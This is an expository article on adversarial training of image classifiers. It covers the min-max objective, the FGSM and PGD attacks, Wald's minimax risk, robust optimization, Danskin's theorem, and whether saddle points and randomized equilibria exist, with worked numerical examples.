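# The min-max formulation of adversarial training and Danskin's theorem

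## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within strict limits, to make the model fail. The model is usually an image classifier, a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Today the classifier is almost always a neural network. Researchers have proposed many other defences, but Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, calls adversarial training the most reliable one known.

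### Ordinary training

The vector θ contains a neural network classifier's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often many millions) that determine how it classifies an image. For an image x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the network's answer is. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

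Training is a search for a θ with a small average loss over a collection of labelled images. The gradient guides the search. Written ∇θ L, it is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter rises and the others stay put. For the function f(a, b) = a² + 3b at the point (1, 2), the gradient is (2, 3). A gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps the opposite way. It draws a small random batch of images, averages their gradients, and applies

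θ ← θ − η · (average over the batch of ∇θ L(θ, x, y)),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Then it draws another batch and repeats.

Standard training with SGD does not account for an attacker. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) conclude that successful attacks should therefore come as no surprise. SGD lowers the average loss on images like those in the data, but a model with a low average loss can still do terribly on a few carefully chosen inputs.

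### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would maximize a network's prediction error. They found changes that people could hardly perceive but that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They changed its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which caused GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to give the picture a different label.

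Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain why small perturbations can have large effects. Take a classifier whose score is the weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If no coordinate of δ may exceed ε in size, the largest possible change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which the attacker achieves by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the change is εmn, so it grows with n even though each input moves by only ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the score can shift by about 4.8, enough to cut a predicted probability of 0.9 to roughly 0.07. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, are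 close enough to linear for small changes to accumulate in the same way.

The perturbation set S defines which attacks a classifier must resist. It contains every change δ that the attacker may add to an input. S is usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of all δ whose coordinates are each at most ε in absolute value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ε = 8/255 as the standard value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each by up to 8 levels. Because these changes are independent, S is a 3,072-dimensional box.

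The box is a conventional but imperfect stand-in for "changes that a person would not notice". A small rotation of a picture is also hard to notice, yet it can change individual pixel values by much more than 8 levels. The MIT notes list rotations, translations and a Euclidean ball among the alternatives. Whatever S is, the parameters θ stay fixed while the attacker looks for the δ in S that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

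### Two attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss by its linear approximation around x and solves that easier problem exactly. Under the approximation, the loss rises by the sum of each input's slope times that input's change. Each coordinate can therefore go to its own limit without regard to the others, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative:

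δ = ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇x is the gradient with respect to the input, which software computes the same way as the gradient for θ. The formula gives the exact worst perturbation for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, but only approximates it for a deep network. The approximation still often causes misclassification. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) made Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassify 89.4% of test images.

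Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x + δₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which returns the nearest point of S when a step has left it. For the box, projection clips each coordinate. A coordinate at 7/255 that moves up by 2/255 reaches 9/255, and projection returns it to 8/255. The name "projected gradient descent" is a little unfortunate, since the procedure climbs the loss and is descent only on the loss's negative. Cevher (2023) calls the name incorrect in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture at EPFL.

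Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10 they ran PGD for seven steps of 2/255, starting from a random point in the box. Seven steps can move a coordinate by up to 14/255, which is most of the box's 16/255 width. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ in S, because the loss of a deep network, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks.

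### One update of adversarial training

The method changes ordinary SGD in one place. It swaps each image in the batch for a perturbed copy, which it makes afresh against the current parameters:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images (x, y).
2. For each image, run PGD at the current θ to find a δ in S with a high loss.
3. Hold every δ fixed and compute the average over the batch of ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y).
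4. Take the step θ ← θ − η · (that average), and go back to the first line.

The gradient in the third line treats each δ as fixed, although δ was computed using θ and a slightly different θ would have produced a slightly or very different δ. In the code of the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the attack function explicitly detaches δ from the record that the software keeps for computing derivatives. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed this issue for FGSM. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient that passes through it cannot carry information about how the attack would change with the parameters. They also tried gentler attacks with useful derivatives and included this dependence in the gradient, but the benefit from training was smaller.

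The procedure is expensive. With seven PGD steps, each update needs seven gradient computations for the attack before the one that changes θ, and Pan puts the total at about ten times the cost of ordinary training. In return, the networks do become much harder to fool. In the tutorial's MNIST example, with ε = 0.1, PGD caused errors on about 71% of test images after ordinary training and on 2.8% after adversarial training. CIFAR-10 is harder. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and measured the share of test images that it classified correctly at ε = 8/255:

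| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row had learned to handle the one perturbation per image that FGSM produces, but it had no resistance to the others in the box. A low loss at the perturbations used in training does not make a network robust if the loss is high elsewhere in S.

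### What the update is meant to lower

Some notation makes this exact. For a single labelled image (x, y), let

g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) and φ(θ) = the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all δ in S.

Here g is the loss at one perturbation, and φ is the worst-case loss. A maximizer is a δ at which g(θ, δ) equals φ(θ). Adversarial training aims to find a θ that makes φ small on average over the images. When φ is small for an image, no perturbation in S causes a large loss, whichever algorithm an attacker uses to find it.

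In this example of logistic regression with two weights, a gradient step taken with the worst perturbation held fixed lowers the worst-case loss φ. Take weights w = (2, −1), an input x = (0.5, 0.3) with a positive label, and ε = 0.1. The score w·x is 0.7, and the loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is about 0.403. The worst perturbation is δ = (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.513. With δ fixed, the gradient in w is about (−0.16, −0.16), and a step with η = 1 moves the weights to (2.16, −0.84). Neither weight has changed sign, so the same δ is still the worst one, and φ has fallen from 0.513 to 0.463.

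In a deep network, a weight update may change which perturbation is worst. Suppose the loss is 0.90 at one perturbation, δ₁, 0.89 at another, δ₂, and lower everywhere else in S. The update uses the gradient at δ₁. If the step lowers the loss at δ₁ to 0.80 but raises the loss at δ₂ to 0.95, φ rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If the step were one tenth as long and both losses changed in proportion, they would end at 0.890 and 0.896, and φ would fall slightly, to 0.896.

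Whether an update goes in a good direction is therefore a matter of what happens for very short steps, and the directional derivative measures that. Boyd, in *Subgradients*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the standard definition. For a direction h,

φ'(θ, h) = the limit of (φ(θ + t·h) − φ(θ)) / t as t shrinks to zero through positive values.

The directional derivative is one-sided because t is never negative. For |u| at u = 0, it equals 1 in both directions, +1 and −1, because the function rises both ways. This cannot happen for a function with a gradient, because its directional derivative is the dot product of h with the gradient, which changes sign when h does. For example, the directional derivative of a² + 3b at (1, 2) is 2 in the direction (1, 0) and −2 in the direction (−1, 0).

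A descent direction is an h with φ'(θ, h) < 0, so a small enough step along h lowers φ. If the gradient exists and is not zero, its negative is always a descent direction. In the same example, h = (−2, −3) gives a directional derivative of −13. Moving by 0.1·h lowers the function from 7 to 5.74, but moving by 4·h overshoots and raises it to 19.

Each step of adversarial training moves θ along −∇θ g(θ, δ) for a single perturbation δ. This is a descent direction for the loss with δ held fixed, but the aim is to lower φ, the maximum loss over all of S, which is taken again after every step. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about the derivatives of maxima, to argue that the same direction also lowers φ. However, *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that a step based on the gradient at an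 exact worst-case perturbation can raise the worst-case loss. The direction may fail to lower φ for three reasons: several perturbations may tie for the worst, the network's loss may have a kink at the current θ and so no gradient there, or PGD may return a δ that is only approximately the worst.

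## From Wald's minimax risk to worst-case loss over perturbations

Judging a choice by its worst possible outcome is an old idea in statistics. Mądry and colleagues described their min-max problem as part of robust optimization, a tradition they traced back to Abraham Wald (1902–1950), the founder of statistical decision theory. Wald also minimized a maximum, but he took it over a different set and after averaging over the data, whereas Mądry and colleagues took it before averaging.

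### Wald's minimax risk

In the 1930s statisticians had separate theories for estimating an unknown quantity and for testing a hypothesis. Wald's 1939 paper, *Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses*, treated both as cases of one decision problem. *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) sets out this problem in modern terms. The statistician knows the set Ω of possible states of nature but not the true state ω, which determines the probability distribution of the data. A decision rule d assigns an action to each possible set of data. A loss function measures how bad each action is in each state, and the risk R(ω, d) is the expected loss from using rule d when ω is the true state.

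Suppose a buyer must accept or reject a lot of machine parts after testing one part. A good lot has 10% defective parts, and a bad lot has 70%. The loss is 4 for rejecting a good lot, 10 for accepting a bad one, and 0 for a correct decision. A buyer who rejects the lot exactly when the tested part is defective rejects a good lot with probability 0.1, for a risk (expected loss) of 0.4, and accepts a bad lot with probability 0.3, for a risk of 3.

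| Rule | Risk if the lot is good | Risk if the lot is bad | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always reject | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Accept if the tested part works | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |

No rule has the lowest risk in both states. Wald's criterion is to choose the rule that attains

the minimum over d of (the maximum over ω in Ω of R(ω, d)).

Such a rule is called a minimax rule, and of these three, the rule that relies on the test is minimax. A buyer who knew that 98% of lots are good would do better on average by accepting every lot, at an expected cost of 0.20 per lot, compared with 0.45 when using the test. Wald thought it was also reasonable to minimize such a weighted average, but he doubted that a statistician's prior beliefs about the states could be turned into meaningful weights.

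The theory also allows rules that involve chance. If the buyer relies on the test with probability 0.61 and otherwise rejects the lot outright, the risk is about 1.82 whether the lot is good or bad. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, the 1939 paper proves more generally that a minimax rule has constant risk under certain regularity conditions.

Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, returned to the criterion, and Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions. A 1950 book of the same title describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which the statistician picks the rule and an imaginary opponent, Nature, picks the state. The statistician's loss is the risk. How much Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on such games is disputed, according to the International Encyclopedia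 of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008).

### Robust optimization

Robust optimization applies the worst-case criterion to optimization problems with uncertain data, usually without any probabilities. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) explain in *Understanding Adversarial Training* that a solution that is optimal for the measured data may become a bad one, or violate a constraint, when the data change slightly. The modeller therefore specifies an uncertainty set, which contains every value the data might take, and looks for the solution with the lowest worst-case cost among those that satisfy the constraints for every member of the set. This problem is called the robust counterpart of the original. Allen Soyster published an early version for linear programmes in 1973, and the standard textbook is *Robust Optimization* (2009), by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski.

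Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kg and holds a crates of 20 kg and b crates of 30 kg. Twenty of each weigh exactly 1,000 kg. If the true weight of each kind of crate can differ by up to 1 kg, that load could weigh 1,040 kg. The robust counterpart replaces the constraint 20a + 30b ≤ 1,000 with 21a + 31b ≤ 1,000, which permits at most 19 of each.

A single inequality covers the infinitely many possible weights for which the original constraint had to hold. In general, if each coefficient in a sum c·z may be off by up to ρ, the largest possible value of the sum is c·z + ρ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z's entries. Shaham and colleagues note that some counterparts are harder to solve than the original problem.

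### The robust counterpart of logistic regression

For logistic regression, the same calculation gives an exact formula for the worst-case loss. With a label y of +1 or −1, the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The margin y w·x is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is confidently right. The perturbation set S is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ, and the loss rises as the margin falls. As with any linear score, the attacker does the most damage by moving every input by ε, here to δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ). This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and therefore

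the maximum over δ in S of log(1 + exp(−y w·(x + δ))) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

Training can minimize the right-hand side directly, without running an attack. In the earlier two-weight example, with w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.3), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, ‖w‖₁ is 3, and the formula gives the same worst-case loss as before, 0.513. The weights (1.4, 0) give the same margin and ordinary loss on this input, but their ‖w‖₁ is 1.4. This lowers the worst-case loss to log(1 + e^(−0.56)), about 0.452, so they are better under the robust training objective.

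Huang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) that this objective appears in Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, and they extend it to perturbations bounded in other norms. For example, if the attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of at most c, the margin falls by c times the Euclidean length of w. They also proved that the robust problem is still convex, so any local minimum is global. This holds because −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁ is convex in w, and log(1 + eᵘ) is convex and increasing in u.

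The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the ℓ1 regularization penalty that statisticians add to the loss to keep weights small, but it sits inside the logarithm, so its effect depends on the margin. Lowering the margin by 0.3 adds only 0.002 to the loss of an example with margin 5, but 0.298 at margin −5. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference from ordinary regularization with a single input x = 1, a positive label and an attack radius of 0.5. The attack adds 0.186 to the loss at w = 2 but only 0.007 at w = 10, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty would be five times as large at w = 10 as at w = 2.

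Large perturbations also fix a known problem with logistic regression. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, scaling up its weights w always lowers the ordinary loss, so no best w exists. Huang and colleagues show that the robust problem does have a solution if the perturbations are large enough to destroy the separation. Take a positive example at x = 0.5 and a negative one at x = −0.5. With ε = 0.6, both have the worst-case margin 0.5w − 0.6|w|, which is negative for every w except zero, so the best choice is w = 0. With ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin for positive w is 0.2w, so increasing w still always lowers the loss.

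### From linear classifiers to neural networks

Researchers were training linear classifiers against worst-case inputs well before adversarial examples became a topic in deep learning. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis considered an adversary who can delete up to K features from each example, such as words from an e-mail. The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. If four features contribute 3, 2, 1 and −1 to the margin and K is 1, the margin falls from 5 to 2. The worst deletion is chosen separately for each example, as the worst δ is for each image in adversarial training.

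In 2009, Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor used a different adversary, which has one budget for the total size of all perturbations and can divide it among the training examples in any way. They studied the support vector machine, a linear classifier usually trained with a penalty on the size of its weights. They proved that when no linear classifier can separate the data, this penalized problem is equivalent to a robust problem with their adversary and no penalty.

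In November 2015 both Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues wrote the training of neural networks as a min-max problem. Both papers minimize, over θ,

the sum over training examples i of (the maximum over δᵢ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)).

Huang and colleagues presented this as a principled replacement for earlier methods, which they criticized as heuristics with no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers are robust. They also justified using the gradient at a maximizer by arguing that it equals the gradient of the worst-case loss for almost every θ, provided the worst-case loss is Lipschitz in θ. Shaham and colleagues arrived at the formula through robust optimization, with a small ball around each training image as the uncertainty set.

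Both groups used linear approximations rather than solving the inner maximization exactly, and Shaham and colleagues took only one ascent step on the perturbation for each descent step on θ. Their results still looked promising. Huang and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, with perturbations of Euclidean length 1.5. Under their strongest attack, its accuracy was 50.1% after ordinary training, about 90% after training with Goodfellow and colleagues' method, and 96.3% after training with their own. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 perturbed digits that their ordinary network misclassified, and a network trained with ℓ∞ perturbations classified 80% of them correctly. This is a rather weak test, because the perturbations were made to fool the ordinary network. When Shaham and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, they used only FGSM.

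Mądry and colleagues published their version in 2017 as equation 2.1:

minimize over θ: ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here E is the expected value over images x and labels y from the data distribution D, so ρ(θ) is the average over D of φ(θ), the worst-case loss on a single image. They called minimizing ρ(θ) a saddle point problem, which implies that its solutions are saddle points. The formula is the same as the one from 2015, except that it has an expectation instead of a sum over training examples.

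Their main additions were a stronger attack and evidence that it was strong enough. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the box around the image and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as evidence that the inner maximization, which the 2015 papers had considered hard, was manageable in practice. They then trained with several PGD steps per update and tested the result against a wider range of attacks.

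Mądry and colleagues also criticized the earlier evaluations. They say that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on that image, so FGSM must have failed to find many successful perturbations.

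### What a small worst-case loss guarantees

Mądry and colleagues chose the worst-case loss as their objective because a small value means that no attack in S succeeds. Cross-entropy loss is below log 2, about 0.693, exactly when the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 1/2, and it must then choose that label. So if φ(θ) < log 2 for an image, the network classifies every perturbed version of it correctly.

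The average ρ(θ) bounds the share of images an attacker can fool. Each such image has a perturbation at which the correct label gets a probability of at most 1/2, so its worst-case loss is at least 0.693. The other images' losses are not negative, so the share is at most ρ(θ)/0.693, or about 7.2% when ρ(θ) = 0.05.

This guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. A lower bound can be far below the maximum, as FGSM's was for the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network that had no resistance to PGD. The expectation is also over the whole distribution D, which researchers can only estimate from a finite sample of images. A network with a small ρ(θ) may still fail on changes outside S, such as a slight rotation.

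### The maximum inside the expectation

With the risk written out as an expected loss, Wald's problem and adversarial training are:

- Wald: minimize over d the maximum over ω in Ω of E[loss of d when ω is true].
- Adversarial training: minimize over θ the value of E[the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Adversarial training keeps Wald's criterion of choosing the option whose worst case is best, but it applies the maximum at a different step. Wald computes the expected loss for each state of nature and then takes the maximum over states, so the same state applies to all the data the statistician might see. In adversarial training, the distribution D is fixed and the attacker sees each image before choosing a perturbation for it, so each image has its own maximum, inside the expectation.

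The result depends on whether the loss is maximized before or after averaging over the data. Suppose there are two equally common images, a cat and a dog, and two allowed perturbations, a and b. Perturbation a causes a loss of 1 on the cat and 0 on the dog, and b does the opposite. An attacker who must use the same perturbation on both images achieves an average loss of 0.5. An attacker who can choose separately uses a on the cat and b on the dog, for an average of 1. Choosing separately can never give a smaller maximum, because the attacker can still use the same perturbation on every image.

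It is possible to move the maximum outside the average without changing its value, if it then ranges over complete lists of perturbations. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write adversarial training on N images in both ways:

(1/N) · Σᵢ maxᵟⁱ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) = max₍δ₁, …, δN₎ (1/N) · Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The two sides are equal because each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so the best list consists of the best perturbation for each image. For the cat and the dog there are four lists, and (a, b) gives the maximum of 1.

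Adversarial training can even take Wald's form exactly, with a probability distribution as the state of nature. Perturbing every image from D produces a new distribution, Q. The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest move needed to turn one into the other. Here it is the smallest r for which someone could rearrange D into Q without changing any label or moving any image by more than r in ℓ∞ distance. The distributions within distance ε of D form the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε, and

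The expected worst-case loss over perturbations, E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)], equals the maximum of the expected loss E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [L(θ, x, y)] over all distributions Q in the ball.

Any Q in the ball arises from D by moving each image by at most ε, which cannot raise an image's loss above its worst-case loss. The expected loss under Q is therefore at most the left-hand side. Moving every image to its own worst perturbation, which exists when the loss is continuous, gives a distribution in the ball whose expected loss equals the left-hand side, so the two sides are equal.

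The limit on the largest move is essential. The more familiar 1-Wasserstein distance limits only the average move, so with 100 images and an average budget of ε, an attacker could leave 99 images unchanged and move the last one by 100ε. At ε = 8/255, that is more than three times the full range of a pixel. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's shared budget also lets an attacker concentrate the perturbation in this way.

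In this form, Ω is the ball, the state of nature is Q, and the risk is the network's expected loss under Q. One difference remains. In Wald's problem, the buyer tests part of the lot being judged, so the data carry information about the true state. In adversarial training, the training images come from D, and the attacker picks Q after the network's parameters are fixed.

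## Is the min-max problem a saddle point?

In adversarial training, the defender chooses θ first, and the attacker then looks for the worst perturbation δ. If the attacker had to choose δ first, the defender could fit the network to it. Problems in which the order makes no difference have a saddle point. Mądry and colleagues called adversarial training a saddle point problem, but for neural networks nothing guarantees that one exists.

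### The max-min inequality

A saddle point of g is a pair (θ*, δ*) that satisfies, for every θ and every δ in S,

g(θ*, δ) ≤ g(θ*, δ*) ≤ g(θ, δ*).

At a saddle point (θ, δ), the attacker cannot raise the loss by changing δ alone, and the defender cannot lower it by changing θ alone. Game theorists call such a pair a pure Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. "Zero-sum" means that one side loses whatever the other gains, and "pure" means that neither side chooses at random. For example, the function θ² − δ² has a saddle point at (0, 0), because moving θ away from zero raises it and moving δ away from zero lowers it.

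Every function g obeys the max-min inequality:

the maximum over δ of (the minimum over θ of g(θ, δ)) ≤ the minimum over θ of (the maximum over δ of g(θ, δ)).

For any θ₁ and δ₁, the minimum over θ of g(θ, δ₁) is at most g(θ₁, δ₁), which is at most the maximum over δ of g(θ₁, δ). This includes the best choice for each side, so moving second is never worse than moving first. The duality gap is the difference between the min-max and max-min values. When all these maxima and minima exist, g has a saddle point exactly when the gap is zero.

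Minimax theorems give conditions under which the gap is zero. In the standard version, θ and δ range over compact convex sets (in finite dimensions, compact means closed and bounded), and g is continuous, convex in θ for each δ, and concave in δ for each θ. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The function g(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1, has no saddle point. It is convex in both variables, but the theorem requires concavity in δ. If the attacker moves first, the defender sets θ = δ and the loss is 0, so the max-min value is 0. If the defender moves first, the attacker picks the endpoint farther from θ, which gives φ(θ) = (1 + |θ|)². The smallest value of φ is 1, at θ = 0, so the min-max value is 1.

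The min-max problem still has a solution, θ = 0. It lies at a kink in φ, where the slope jumps from −2 to 2 and where δ = 1 and δ = −1 tie as maximizers. (At a tie like this, a step based on only one of the maximizers can raise φ.)

A neural network's loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ. For example, suppose a network has two weights, v and w, and gives an input x the score vwx. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the score x, so for x = 1 with a positive label, the logistic loss is 0.313 at each. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 0.693. The loss is therefore not convex in the weights, because a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the ends. The loss is not concave in δ either, because PGD can get stuck at local maxima that are not global, and every local maximum of a concave function is global. In papers on adversarial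 training, "saddle point problem" therefore usually just means "min-max problem".

### Attackers and classifiers that randomize

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which the defender picks a binary classifier and the attacker picks a perturbation for every input. The payoff is the error rate. If there is no penalty for perturbing inputs, this game can have a saddle point. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1, and the attacker may move each input by up to 0.5. Against a boundary at 0, the attacker does best by shifting the two classes towards each other by 0.5, which raises the error rate from 16% to 31%. The centres are then −0.5 and +0.5, so 0 is still the best boundary, and neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

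Pinot and colleagues considered this equilibrium pathological, because the attacker perturbs even inputs that cannot cross the boundary. They introduced a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved, and proved that no saddle point then exists. With the penalty, the attacker moves only the inputs that can cross. The attack moves the positive inputs out of a strip on the positive side of the boundary, so the defender does better by relabelling that strip as negative. The old attack is then no longer the best one.

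They concluded that no deterministic classifier can be optimal against every attack. Adversarial training has the weaker goal of finding the θ with the smallest worst-case loss. Such a θ can exist even when there is no equilibrium, as θ = 0 does for (θ − δ)².

They also proved that, under the same penalty, a random mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier. The mixture combines that classifier with a best response to the attack on it. On CIFAR-10, their mixture of two networks had 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unperturbed images, the mixture had 80% accuracy and the single network had 83%. But PGD may miss successful perturbations, so part of the gain under attack may come from PGD working poorly against mixtures.

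Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomize too. In their example, half of all inputs are at 0 with the label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and +1 with the label +1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ only to the right of 1/2. The attacker moves the inputs at −1 and +1 to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong, and must then decide where to send the inputs that started at 0:

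| Inputs at 0 move to | Error of f₁ | Error of f₂ | Error of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| +1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| −1 or +1, by coin flip | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Without randomization, the error is 100% if the defender moves first and 50% if the attacker does. When both sides flip coins, it is 75% in either order, and neither side gains by changing its plan. But the example compares only two classifiers. A classifier that always predicts +1 would have 50% error under any attack, so the best classifier here does not need to randomize.

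Meunier and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for any bounded loss under mild continuity conditions, if the learner and the adversary may both randomize. This works because the expected loss is linear in each side's probabilities, and therefore convex in the learner's and concave in the adversary's. Approximate equilibria therefore exist for any positive tolerance, and exact ones exist if the parameter set is compact and the loss satisfies a further continuity condition in θ.

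When the loss is convex in θ and the set of parameters is convex, only the attacker needs to randomize. For the loss (θ − δ)², if the attacker picks δ = 1 or δ = −1 by coin flip, the expected loss is θ² + 1. The defender's best reply is θ = 0, with a loss of 1, so the max-min and min-max values are now equal. Randomizing leaves the worst-case loss φ unchanged, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, and raises only the max-min value.

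For deep networks, the theorem requires a probability distribution over parameter vectors, whereas adversarial training produces a single θ. Meunier and colleagues approximated such a distribution with a few ResNet-18 networks, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little over one percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long.

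### When the defender may use any function

The gap can also close if the defender can choose any Borel measurable function, instead of only the parameters of a network. Borel measurable functions include practically every function one could write down. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) proved that min-max equals max-min in this setting in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*. Their attacker picks distributions from the ∞-Wasserstein ball and may split the probability at one input among several perturbations. Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog had proved a similar theorem for the error rate in 2021. Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to surrogate losses, the smoother functions that training minimizes in place of the error rate, including the logistic loss.

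They also proved that optimal attacks exist and that each is optimal against every function with the smallest worst-case loss. This may help explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another. The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because they can represent only some functions and their parameters affect the output in a non-convex way.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended this approach to any number of classes and to convex losses such as cross-entropy. The worst-case loss of the best measurable function is a lower bound for every neural network. For a finite dataset, the paper's reformulation makes computing this bound a finite-dimensional convex problem.

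With two classes and no penalty for attacking, some deterministic classifier always achieves the lowest worst-case error, according to *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026). With three classes, the best classifier may have to split its probability among labels. In an example from the same paper, every optimal classifier gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3 at one point, because the attacker could exploit any other split.

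A simpler case shows how much randomization can help. Three equally common images with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9, and the attacker can move each by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two images to a common point, but not all three. To protect an image, a deterministic classifier must give that image's label to every point it shares with the others. It can therefore protect only one image, and the attacker fools it on at least two of the three. If the classifier instead flips a coin between the two possible labels at each shared point, its expected error rate is 1/2.

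Gradient methods can sometimes find an equilibrium even when the loss is not convex in the parameters. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves this for games between two sufficiently wide two-layer networks. Alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium, with high probability over the networks' random starting weights, if the payoff is convex in one network's output and concave in the other's. Adversarial training generally lacks this structure, because δ passes through the classifier and the loss is not concave in δ.

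### Best responses and single gradient steps

Even when a saddle point exists, optimizing the attacker and defender in turn may fail to find it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022). In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation of every example, and the defender then trains a new classifier to the optimum on the perturbed data.

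Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones, and ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts its average for positive examples to −0.01. The retrained classifier then gives it a negative weight, so the attacker shifts the original average to 0.03 instead. Retraining on those examples makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

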